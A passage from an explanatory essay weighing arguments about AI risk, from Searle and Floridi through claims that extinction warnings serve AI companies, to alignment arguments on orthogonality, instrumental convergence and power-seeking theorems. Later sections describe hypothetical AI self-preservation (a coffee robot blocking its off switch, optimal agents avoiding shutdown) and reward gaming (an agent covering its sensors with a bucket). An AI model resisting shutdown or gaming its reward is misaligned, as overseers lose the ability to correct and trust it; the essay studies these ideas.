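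Hibbard is a little unfair when he also attacks Searle for writing that behaviour is irrelevant if the inner processes are wrong, because Searle wrote that about building an artificial brain, where it makes sense. Searle goes wrong when he moves from "no malice" to "no real danger". He accepts that a conscious person could program robots to kill, but rejects the idea that computers could set out to kill from their own desires. Mrs Hale's case fits neither description. The instruction to cut paid hours and the gap in the records were enough to make the program merge her visits, without any person telling it to or any desire of its own. According to MIRI, Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious, so Searle refuted a premise that Bostrom hadn't used.

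The gap is clearest in Levine's version of the conclusion. He writes that computers are no more likely than tables and chairs to rise up against us. He may be right about rebellion, but people rely on computers, unlike tables, to plan the insulin visits. Like Mrs Hale, the castaway in Bender and Koller's story is in danger partly because she relies on something that doesn't understand her.

### What a machine would need in order to care

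In April 2026 Amanda Gefter made a more biological version of the argument from origins in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* She read the transcripts behind some famous stories of scheming chatbots and found that researchers had prompted much of the behaviour. She takes her theoretical case from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, whose school traces all thinking to the way living things keep themselves alive.

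Di Paolo starts with a cell, which constantly rebuilds itself. To do this it must take in matter and energy, but it must also keep itself separate from its surroundings or it will dissolve into them. Its membrane does both by letting some things through and keeping others out. Some things are therefore good for the cell and others bad, because its existence depends on what it does next. On this view, caring requires a body whose parts depend on one another and on the outside world, and will fall apart if things go wrong. A language model has no such body, and it doesn't decay when it produces the wrong words.

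Gefter uses this argument against Geoffrey Hinton, who told her that an intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals would realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. She answers that self-preservation has to be the central goal, not a subgoal. A machine that truly cared about existing would put its own needs before its users' tasks. Di Paolo imagines a robot that overheats when it works and so asks whether the job could wait until tomorrow. Such a machine would be a poor product, and Gefter finds it ironic that companies advertise their systems with stories about a will to live.

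This is an attractive account of caring, but it doesn't answer Hinton, whose argument doesn't require machines to care about anything. A chess program protects its queen without being attached to it, because losing the queen usually makes winning harder and the program's calculations reflect that. A planning program could likewise favour rotas that keep it running, without minding whether it exists. Hinton may still be wrong, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a better reason for thinking so in the same essay. She says that a person sent out for coffee doesn't start hoarding resources to make sure nothing can stop the errand, and she regards the idea that intelligence works that way as an unsupported assumption. Whether her objection holds depends on evidence about how intelligent systems behave.

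Mitchell thinks mindless systems can still be dangerous. She told Gefter that people trust them too much, and that if the systems have access to somebody's bank account, then "even if they're just role-playing, it could still have catastrophic effects".

### Who has to answer for the machine

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson is concerned mainly with what people could get away with by misdescribing machines. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson (2016) argues that people are responsible for robots because they control whether and how to create them. Anyone who blames a robot for what they designed it to do is, in her view, disowning their own design. She compares a robot with a dog or a car. If a dog kills a child, no court convicts the owner of murder, but the owner can be guilty of negligence or manslaughter. Bryson sees no reason to treat a robot's owner differently. She also rejects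 the excuse that a complex system did something unexpected, since designers have a duty to watch for such effects.

She had helped write this into British policy. In 2011 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder of science, adopted five principles of robotics, including "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." The drafters worried that talk of robot ethics would let companies and governments avoid their own obligations.

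Bryson defines moral action in a way that could let a machine qualify as a moral agent. Several actions must be open to the machine, society must regard one as better, and the machine must be able to recognise that one and act accordingly. She argues that people can choose whether to build such machines and whether to treat them as moral agents, and that they would do better not to do either. Véliz takes the stronger view that an algorithm can't be a moral agent, because it feels nothing.

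Véliz adapts the philosophical zombie, a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Her "moral zombie" gives to charity, insults people and saves lives, all without empathy or guilt. She argues that a moral agent must be able to act for reasons, and that a reason is something that matters to the one who acts on it. "Entities that do not feel cannot value," she writes, so they can't act for moral reasons. A being that can't experience pain also can't understand what it means to inflict it. On her account, if a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, the person's aching arms merely trigger an instruction and don't give the robot a reason to help.

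Véliz admits that she can't prove her premise that algorithms feel nothing. She adds that she can't prove it about rocks either, and thinks that anyone who believes an algorithm can feel should supply the evidence. Another objection is that people can follow a moral rule without having felt the harm it prevents. For example, someone who has never had diabetes can understand why Mrs Hale needs insulin. Véliz can reply that this person knows what it is to be ill and afraid, while the algorithm has no such experience.

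Both writers explain why loose talk about machines does damage. Véliz quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who called some of the field's favourite words "linguistic Trojan horses" because they bring in human concepts that don't belong in a description of a computer. "The system cancelled her evening visit" is an example. It leaves out the manager who set the target, the developer who left no space for medication, and whoever decided that a carer needn't approve the changes. Véliz's own example is advertising for expensive, low-quality private colleges in the United States. Algorithms find likely customers by looking for people in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The algorithm doesn't intend to harm them and can't question whether its objective is decent, but the people who set the objective can.

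Of the four arguments, this one is the most useful to a regulator, and it can be true even if machines are dangerous. Véliz notes that hurricanes do great harm without being agents. Bryson's comparison with dogs even presupposes danger, since laws about owners' responsibility exist because dogs bite. A court could use the argument to decide whom to summon after Mrs Hale's accident, but nobody could use it to estimate how likely the next accident is or how many people it might hurt. The threat of a trial is also little protection against a disaster so large that no courts would survive it.

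Bryson writes that a self-learning system "would rapidly evolve preferences that suit its machine nature, not ours", so she doesn't assume that machines will stay harmless by nature. She concludes, as an alignment researcher could, that people have an ethical obligation to design their technology, and their laws, so that humans remain in charge of it.

### Agency without a mind

Searle denies that machines have any agency, but Floridi argues that they can be agents without having minds. In a 2004 paper that Véliz discusses, he and J. W. Sanders call something an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can adapt the rules by which it changes. None of these conditions requires consciousness or understanding. Computer systems can meet them, and what such systems do can be good or bad for people. Floridi and Sanders conclude that there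 can be artificial moral agents with a "mind-less morality", and they treat whether anyone deserves blame as a separate question. Floridi later described AI in general as agency without intelligence.

Véliz objects that acting without human help is no sign of moral agency, because a tornado does that too. A tornado fails the full test because it doesn't adapt its rules to what it encounters, but she is right that the test leaves out most of what people mean by "moral". The two sides disagree partly about what "moral agent" means. Véliz reserves the term for beings that can understand what they do to others, while Floridi and Sanders extend it to anything that acts and can do good or evil. Both could agree that the care program adjusts the rounds by itself, understands nothing and has hurt someone.

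In his letter about Searle's review, Floridi writes that computers can't think or know. He describes today's systems as ordinary artefacts that beat us at more and more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster", and says they can do this because people have rebuilt the world to suit them. He sees the pressing problem as "what our environments are gradually enabling them to achieve".

The care agency did some of this rebuilding. Before the program could plan the rounds, somebody had to reduce each client to an address and a number of minutes. That made fast planning possible, but it left out Mrs Hale's need for insulin. A neighbour with a paper diary would have planned more slowly and probably remembered the insulin. On Floridi's account, the danger depends on how much of the world people have arranged for the machine to act on, and it can grow while the machine stays just as mindless.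 If the agency also let the program hire staff, answer complaints and order medicines, a mistake could hurt far more people.

Floridi doesn't share the fear of superintelligence. His essay *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence Is H.A.L.* borrows the name of the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* to stand for "Humanity At Large". He would look for a remedy in what people do, and the care agency could require an experienced carer to approve every change to the rota. This works only while the carer can see what is wrong with a plan. If a much more capable planner produced rotas that no carer could check, Floridi's account of agency would give no reason to expect them to be safe.

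## The case that talk of superintelligence serves the companies

Floridi thinks people should examine human choices before machine minds, and many critics of the superintelligence debate start with the choices of the people who sell AI. Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023 and kept building more powerful systems. O'Sullivan sees the same pattern across the industry. He writes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for Noema, that "the loudest prophets of superintelligence are those building the very systems they warn against," and he calls their prophecy a strategy for power.

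This accusation can mean that companies benefit from the warnings, that they issue the warnings in order to benefit, or that the warnings are false. Financial accounts, polls and voting records can show who benefits. Intention is harder to prove, because the proof requires private documents or conduct that would make no sense if the warnings were sincere. Whether the warnings are false depends on what AI systems can do, which financial accounts don't show.

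### How a warning can pay

The simplest suggestion is that when a company calls its technology dangerous, it also advertises how powerful that technology is. O'Sullivan argues that investors stop applying ordinary business measures to a company that claims to be building humanity's last invention, and he thinks this explains why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. In September 2026 an essayist in The Contrarian applied the idea to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI called a "warning shot" for the world. The essayist thinks OpenAI was also hinting to future shareholders that it had made a powerful weapon, while granting that the attack was a strong demonstration of a dangerous technology.

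This is plausible, but O'Sullivan offers little evidence for it. OpenAI promised enormous profits along with its warnings, and the promise alone could explain Microsoft's investment. To measure what the warnings added, someone would have to compare investors who heard only the promise with investors who heard both. Fear also has drawbacks for the companies. In NBC's exit poll for the American midterm elections of November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Talk of extinction wasn't solely to blame, since data centres and a series of cyberattacks had contributed to that mood, but an industry that wants friendly legislators has little reason to welcome such hostility.

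Critics also think the warnings make the companies indispensable. If a machine might end civilisation and only a few laboratories understand it, governments will ask those laboratories what to do. A columnist for ITWeb, a South African technology site, calls the result regulatory capture, meaning oversight that serves the firms it should scrutinise. A firm can achieve this without writing the rules, by influencing which risks officials notice and whose expertise they respect. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, O'Shaughnessy (2023) describes one way this could happen. Fear of superintelligence turns AI into a matter of national security, so leaders discuss it in places like the National Security Council and the G7. Civil society groups, which know most about AI's effects on civil rights, are not part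 of those discussions.

The ITWeb columnist compares AI companies with the tobacco industry, which worked to weaken public health measures, and with an oil company whose public statements contradicted its own climate projections. The comparison supports the worry about capture, but it fits poorly with the charge that AI companies exaggerate the danger. Tobacco and oil companies profited by playing danger down, so an AI company that followed their example would tell everyone its models are safe.

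In 2023 Altman proposed that the US government license companies to train advanced models. The Conversation reported that Emad Mostaque, then head of the rival company Stability AI, called licences "a kinda moat". A large company can pay lawyers and auditors to obtain a licence, while a small company or a group of volunteers may have to give up. O'Shaughnessy raised the same concern. This concern is a good reason to design a licensing scheme carefully, but it is weak evidence of Altman's motives, because almost any safety rule, such as strict aircraft maintenance, costs small firms proportionally more.

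### Later machines and missing culprits

O'Shaughnessy's best evidence concerns the timing of rules. In the summer of 2023 the White House negotiated voluntary commitments with leading AI developers that covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", as companies such as OpenAI had lobbied for. The commitments therefore did little to address the reliability or economic effects of the products then going on sale. Many of the same companies were laying off the teams that worked on those problems. Altman had already told Congress that his licensing scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today". Members of both parties praised his candour, and he brushed off their questions about privacy and copyright.

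These facts show a benefit to the companies more clearly than any claim about investors does, because the agreement's terms exempt existing products. They don't show that Altman invented a danger to obtain that exemption, since someone who sincerely feared only later models would also have asked for rules about later models. O'Shaughnessy doesn't accuse the companies of lying, either. He thought that superintelligence could be neither proved nor disproved, and that officials with limited time had to choose. His account of the lobbying has held up better than his suspicion that rising costs and a shortage of good text might stall progress.

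*Nature* had been blunter in a June 2023 editorial: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." The editors called for serious discussion of actual risks and for action to contain them. In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly quote the editorial and object that nobody has to choose between the two kinds of risk. They also doubt that a journal's editors had the expertise to dismiss a danger that many leading AI scientists took seriously. That objection answers the charge of "fearmongering", which implies that the warnings are baseless, but it doesn't answer O'Shaughnessy's complaint, because a well-founded warning can still help a company avoid answering questions about copyright.

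The Contrarian's essayist calls superintelligence the "ultimate" "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for something that lets people pass the blame along until it disappears. The more people discuss what the technology might decide to do, the essayist argues, the less they discuss what its makers are doing with it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could have said "look at this weapon we made and the crime we did with it". Instead, in the essayist's telling, the company presented a mysterious creature that it had discovered and asked for more resources to control it. Questions about who had set the agents loose, and with what security, then got less attention than they deserved.

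This is the Dutch parents' problem on a larger scale, with an imagined future machine in place of the risk model. It describes a temptation very well, but it is less certain that the public has given in to it. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that after the midterms Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they would have to plant forests to supply the paper. People who believe that a machine acted by itself may also become angrier with the company that let it.

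### Making the future look fixed

O'Sullivan calls the last mechanism the "manufacture of inevitability". Executives say that general AI is coming whether people like it or not, and that if their company slows down, a less careful rival or China will build it first. Investors then fund the companies because the technology seems near, researchers join them because the future seems to be there, and governments hold back from regulating for fear of handicapping their own firms. All of this helps make the prediction come true, while other kinds of AI, such as systems that can explain their decisions, lose funding and staff. O'Sullivan adds that forecasters have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades ever since the mid-twentieth century, which is soon enough to attract investment but too far off for anyone to be held to the date.

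The argument about dates was stronger when forecasters talked in decades. Coxon speaks of the end of this decade, so people can check his forecast fairly soon. The charge of treating superintelligence as inevitable fits the executives racing to build it far better than it fits many of the people who warn about it. Those who signed the petition to ban superintelligence evidently believe governments can prevent it. O'Sullivan and the petitioners both want the public to decide whether anyone should build it, and both object to companies that treat the question as closed.

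ITWeb's columnist cites the Y2K scare to show how talk of doom can make a fixable fault look like an unavoidable disaster. Many older programs stored years as two digits, and people feared that computers would fail when 1999 became 2000. The columnist is right that the fault had known causes and practical remedies, but also acknowledges that engineers had to do a great deal of work before the deadline. It is hard to believe that so many organisations would have paid for that work if nobody had been frightened.

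### The ideological version

Some critics think that money explains only part of this. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue in "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, that a family of ideologies drives both the race to build general AI and the fear of it. Torres made up the acronym and explains it in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*:

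- Transhumanism: the project of using technology to turn humans into superior "posthumans".
- Extropianism: the name under which transhumanists first organised, in the late 1980s.
- Singularitarianism: the belief that technological change, perhaps driven by self-improving AI, will outrun human understanding and help bring about utopia.
- Cosmism: the hope that people will merge with machines, upload their minds and eventually re-engineer the universe.
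- Rationalism: a community that formed around the website LessWrong and tries to improve how people reason.
- Effective altruism: a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism, which grew out of effective altruism.

According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres built their case from the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on the links between organisations, and histories of eugenics, the attempt to "improve" the human stock by controlling who has children. They found a common ancestry, overlapping membership, a shared belief in both utopia and apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes including a preoccupation with IQ, and enormous wealth. By their count, current and former billionaires connected with these ideas have given tens of billions of dollars to related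 causes.

Some of the links are easy to verify. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory. He also co-founded and funded the Future of Life Institute, a leading critic of the AI race, which organised the pause letter. Torres sees no contradiction in this and argues that people who expect a superintelligent machine to create paradise will naturally worry most about a faulty one that destroys everything, including that paradise.

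Gebru and Torres argue that a laboratory that says it is protecting humanity's future can call itself a safety organisation while it releases unsafe products and gathers power. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page presenting their paper, Gebru's institute DAIR mocks chief executives who promise utopia any day now for the "measly price" of seven trillion dollars, a figure it attributes to Altman.

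In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article for the magazine Asterisk, Brennan accepts that the label can help outsiders. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay costs lives, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about nearly everything except the rules of liberal democracy. But Brennan argues that it is a mistake to treat the assumptions behind a conversation as a creed that everyone in it holds. Plenty of effective altruists who don't want to become posthuman still fear advanced AI, because they expect it soon. In Brennan's account, whether people worry more about AI or the climate depends mainly on whether they think AI may kill everyone within 30 years, and little on their philosophies.

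*Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, argues that if a movement is eugenicist because it descends from eugenics, then a man whose great-great-grandfather was a eugenicist must be one too. Philosophers call the error of judging an idea by its origin the genetic fallacy. The objection is a decisive reply to anyone who cites Huxley to show that AI is harmless. But Gebru and Torres mostly ask why companies pursue general AI at all, and ancestry and funding are proper evidence on that question. An idea's origins also affect how much its popularity counts in its favor. O'Sullivan argues that fear of superintelligence spread because a wealthy movement paid for it and placed its people in government. If he is right, the number of people who hold the fear is weaker evidence that it is true, though the arguments for it are no better or worse than before.

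One of the paper's arguments doesn't depend on ancestry. Gebru and Torres point out that engineers test a product against its intended use, and that nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything, because nobody can say what it should or should not do. They recommend building systems with a defined purpose instead. Somebody who feared extinction could accept all of this. Torres, a leading critic of the ideology, seems to take the danger seriously too. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that, if advanced technologies go on developing at the present rate, a global catastrophe is almost certainly "a matter of when rather than if", and adds that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research.

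The ideological version of the argument also weakens the commercial one. O'Sullivan says the whole business is about profit. Torres says Microsoft and Google certainly want profit, but the belief in utopia matters just as much. To the extent that Torres is right, many of the people who warn about superintelligence mean what they say, and the companies benefit from a fear they didn't need to invent.

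### What the companies did with their influence

What executives do is better evidence of their intentions than where their ideas came from. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the extinction statement, argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments. None of them did. This is a fair reply to anyone who claimed that the machines of 2023 were about to kill us. It works less well against an executive who fears a later machine and expects a rival to build it anyway. O’Sullivan calls that reasoning paranoid because it treats speed as a form of safety, but a person can sincerely believe it.

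O'Sullivan finds a better test in what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. Staff who had joined to save humanity threatened to leave unless he came back, and Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed. Within days he had returned, and three of the four directors who removed him were leaving the board. O'Sullivan concludes that talk of saving humanity gives way when it threatens capital. The episode does show that commercial interests won, but the board had not accused Altman of endangering humanity, so the employees were not choosing between him and human survival.

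Companies' responses to proposed laws give a clearer test, because a law can cost them money. In 2024 the Californian state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the most expensive models guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it and said that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill, and in 2025 Anthropic endorsed Wiener's next one, SB 53. OpenAI's opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that it wanted regulation to keep out competitors. It fits better with O'Shaughnessy's suspicion that the company preferred rules about machines of the distant future to rules that would soon bind it.

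By 2026 the disagreement had moved into elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025, wants light federal regulation. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) lists OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, and Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, among the network's biggest donors. Public First, which wants stricter rules, has received money from Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei.

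| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed who won | 41 of 48, many in safe seats | 10 of 17 |
| Contest over Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

NDTV Profit published these figures before two of Leading the Future's races were decided. Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, lost his congressional primary. Wiener won his race with Public First's help. Public First, which is funded by people who fear catastrophe, also helped elect Manny Rutinel, a legislator known for his work on a present harm. He is an architect of Colorado's AI law, which was written to prevent discrimination by automated decisions.

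If the warnings are a ploy to win regulation, the companies that issue them should support regulation. Amodei's money is consistent with that, but equally consistent with sincerity, since a man who believed his own warnings would also pay for stricter laws. Brockman's money fits neither explanation, because he helped to fund a campaign against politicians who wanted to act on such fears, even though his company's chief executive had signed the extinction statement. A cynic could explain this by saying that the warnings were aimed at investors and the donations at legislators, although the donations were the Brockmans' own and not OpenAI's. In September Brockman backed out of a further gift of $25 million, according to a New York Times report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. By then both networks had discovered how unpopular the industry was, and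 Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes them changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

Endorsing restraint commits AI companies to much less than a law would. AI companies endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about controlling the speed of the most advanced work, and on 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company might have signed only to look responsible, or because it feared catastrophe but didn't dare stop alone. The Contrarian's essayist suspects that a slowdown would give some companies longer to make profits before they offer shares to the public. A planned offering gives a company reason to look formidable, but also to sound reassuring, since talk of catastrophe could put off investors.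 American securities law also requires companies to tell buyers about serious risks, so even an alarming prospectus would be weak evidence of motive.

### People who warn without a product to sell

The charge of self-interest applies only to people who stand to gain from talk of superintelligence. Undark reports that hundreds of the extinction statement's signatories described themselves as AI scientists, and that they came from universities and civil society as well as industry. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, count more than 100 professors of AI among them. Some people gave something up to speak. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers. A year later Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry OpenAI said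 that it would not take such shares away, but he couldn't have known that when he refused.

O'Sullivan answers that universities need industry's money too, and that young researchers follow the money into work on superintelligence. The Contrarian's essayist makes a similar point about the millions that Silicon Valley donors have given to research groups such as MIRI, but concedes that the field has "plenty of true believers". Funding can explain why so many people study a question. It explains the answers they reach less well, and it can hardly explain why someone would resign. If critics treat salaries, grants and resignations all as signs of a vested interest, then no one's testimony could count against their argument.

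Companies and investors have also played down the danger. LeCun worked for Facebook when he and Zador told readers not to fear the Terminator. Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, puts the probability of doom very low and calls the development of AI "a moral obligation". Critics of the industry seldom claim that LeCun's salary refutes his point about elephants, and they are right not to, because his employer has no effect on how elephants behave.

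Price and Connelly recall an engineer in the opposite position. Roger Boisjoly worked for Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. He warned his managers six months in advance that the rubber seals could fail, and on the eve of the launch in January 1986 he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. NASA officials pressed for a launch, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. Price and Connelly conclude that institutions should filter out attacks on a messenger's motives unless these bear on the credibility of the advice. They have a stake in the matter, since Connelly directs the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and Price used to work there. They also admit that the comparison is imperfect, because Boisjoly's team had designed the part they expected to fail, while nobody has yet built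 the machine that the AI scientists fear. But Boisjoly's employer made the rocket, and the way to check his warning was still to examine the seals.

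## The alignment researchers' reply that a lack of morals is the danger

In 2017 Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argued that AI is not an existential threat. He thought a machine would attack us only if it were "evil" in an emotional sense, and that no programmer would bother to give it greed or a thirst for revenge. He quoted Pinker in support. Torres answered him in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists with *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017), years before coining the acronym TESCREAL.

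Torres replied that no serious expert was worried about an evil machine. Builders who clear land for a suburb destroy ant colonies without hating ants, because they have other aims and own bulldozers. A bulldozer with its throttle wedged forward can also wreck a city without having feelings. Torres called the demand for feelings "a complete red herring". Eliezer Yudkowsky had already written that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but it can use your atoms for something else. *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar, 2016) quotes this sentence, though it opposes his view. Yudkowsky argued the case again with Nate Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

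The strongest form of this reply accepts the critics' premise that machines have no morals, but concludes that this makes them dangerous. People drop many efficient plans because they care who gets hurt. A human dispatcher told to cut paid hours would still have sent somebody to give Mrs Hale her evening insulin, but the care agency's program sent nobody. If machines have no morals, a person's death counts against a plan only if the designers have managed to make it count. A more capable machine can find and carry out more plans, including plans that hurt people.

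### Intelligence and goals

The reply depends on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote him: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He adds that, in principle, an agent could pursue more or less any final goal however intelligent or unintelligent it was. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill in finding means to ends. Müller and Cannon take "more or less" to exclude only paradoxical cases, such as the goal of becoming less intelligent.

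In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an October 2019 essay for IEEE Spectrum, the computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the thesis with a self-driving car. A passenger can give the car any address, and making it a better driver won't cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17. He says engineers take the thesis for granted because reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, works with any reward they choose.

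Bostrom's thesis is only that intelligence doesn't guarantee good morals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people move from "a superintelligence could have a terrible goal" to "it probably will", and so overstate the chance of hostile AI. The criticism is fair, because the thesis doesn't establish how likely a bad goal is. Estimating that requires looking at how companies build and train their systems.

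### The robot that fetches coffee

Instrumental convergence is the other half of the argument, and Russell has a slogan for it in his book *Human Compatible*, which Müller and Cannon quote: a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Engineers give a robot one objective, to bring coffee, and it ranks its plans by how likely each is to end with coffee on the table.
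2. Its model of the world includes the robot itself and an off switch that somebody might press.
3. If somebody presses the switch before the robot returns, no coffee arrives, so a plan that leaves this possibility open ranks lower.
4. If the robot can find a way to prevent the press, such as blocking the switch, a plan that includes this step ranks higher.
5. The robot therefore chooses that plan, unless something in its objective counts against it.

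None of these steps involves fear or a wish to live. They work equally well if the robot's task is to deliver parcels or calculate digits of pi, which is why Bostrom calls such intermediate goals convergent. His list contains self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, better technology and more resources. Russell uses the argument against LeCun's point about survival instincts, saying that nobody has to build one in because a machine will treat survival as a subgoal of almost any task. He also thinks it naive to count on the off switch, since a superintelligent machine would already have thought of it. He compares planning to "just switch it off" to planning to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares.

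Most of the doubt concerns the word "unless" in step 5. Suppose the robot estimates a 97 per cent chance of delivering the coffee if it leaves the switch alone and 99 per cent if it blocks it. A planner that counts only coffee will block the switch to gain two percentage points. If its designers add even a modest penalty for interfering with people, it will leave the switch alone. Melanie Mitchell's objection, that a person sent out for coffee doesn't start hoarding resources, works because that person cares about many things besides coffee. Russell could agree with her about people, but he doubts that engineers can write all those other concerns into a machine.

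### Objectives that leave something out

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model", in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He thinks the method itself is the problem, since nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. Alignment researchers call an objective "misspecified" when it omits something its designers care about.

Russell's present-day example is the recommendation system on a social network, which engineers reward for clicks. It can get more clicks by finding what a user already likes or by gradually changing the user's tastes to something easier to supply, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. Russell says that such systems have learned to manipulate people's preferences, "with disastrous consequences for democratic systems". His essay offers no evidence of the damage to democracy, which would be hard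 to measure. But the design fault is plain enough, and it is the same one that put Mrs Hale in hospital. On this view, present and future harms have a common cause, and a recommendation system does limited damage partly because it can only choose the next post.

Adding the missing morals is hard. Torres imagines telling a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible. The car might run somebody over on the way and deliver its passenger covered in vomit, so the designers add rules about pedestrians, then speed, then short cuts through farm fields. Torres compares values with telephone numbers, because dialling nine digits out of ten correctly doesn't connect you to someone who is 90 per cent like your friend. A superintelligence with even slightly wrong values could therefore be fatal.

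That comparison proves too much, because whether a small error in a machine's values matters depends on what the error is. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a machine that valued drinking green tea slightly too highly would also have the wrong values, but nobody would die as a result. For a catastrophe, the machine must give far too little weight to people losing control of their future, or give something else enough weight to outweigh that loss.

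Researchers have produced many small examples of agents learning the wrong behaviour. In one that Thorstad describes, designers rewarded an agent in a simulated garden for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Sometimes the reward is sound and the agent still learns the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. One agent trained to open chests with keys also acquired the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to chop trees as fast as possible in a place full of trees, then deforested the new places where researchers put it. Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple, and that no known example of misgeneralisation comes close to what a catastrophe would require.

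Thorstad also doubts that the problem applies to language models. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives every living person tumours to run medical trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It refused and replied that it would aim to end suffering rather than create it. He concludes that a system which understands people this well doesn't need a perfectly written instruction.

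This weakens the old picture of a literal-minded machine with a one-sentence goal. But asking a model about imaginary tumours in a chat mainly tests whether it knows what people would object to. It might know this and still do what they object to, like a planner that knows the managers would hate to see Mrs Hale in hospital. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that a program clever enough to subvert society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell made the same point in reply, saying that people's problems could still be "none of its concern". To find out whether a model's moral knowledge guides what it does, researchers have to watch it work with real tools on tasks where a harmful short cut would help it succeed.

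### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Thought experiments about coffee persuade some people, but others think they are really about ambitious humans. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle the matter with mathematics. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model of choice over time. Such a process has a finite number of states, a set of actions, rules for where each action leads, and a reward function that assigns a number to every state. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count.

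They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which they subtract because the agent can no longer influence it. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

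Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been permanently switched off stays in one state, so its power is ½, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose to stay in either of two states has a power of ⅔, the average of the higher of two random numbers. The second agent has more power only because it has more options.

A small example shows how this leads to avoiding shutdown. An agent can either enter a permanent "off" state or walk into a room with two places where it may stay. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these three end states. "Off" gets the highest reward in two of them, so in the other four the best long-run policy is to avoid it. If the room had a thousand places, "off" would get the highest reward in only one of every 1,001 assignments.

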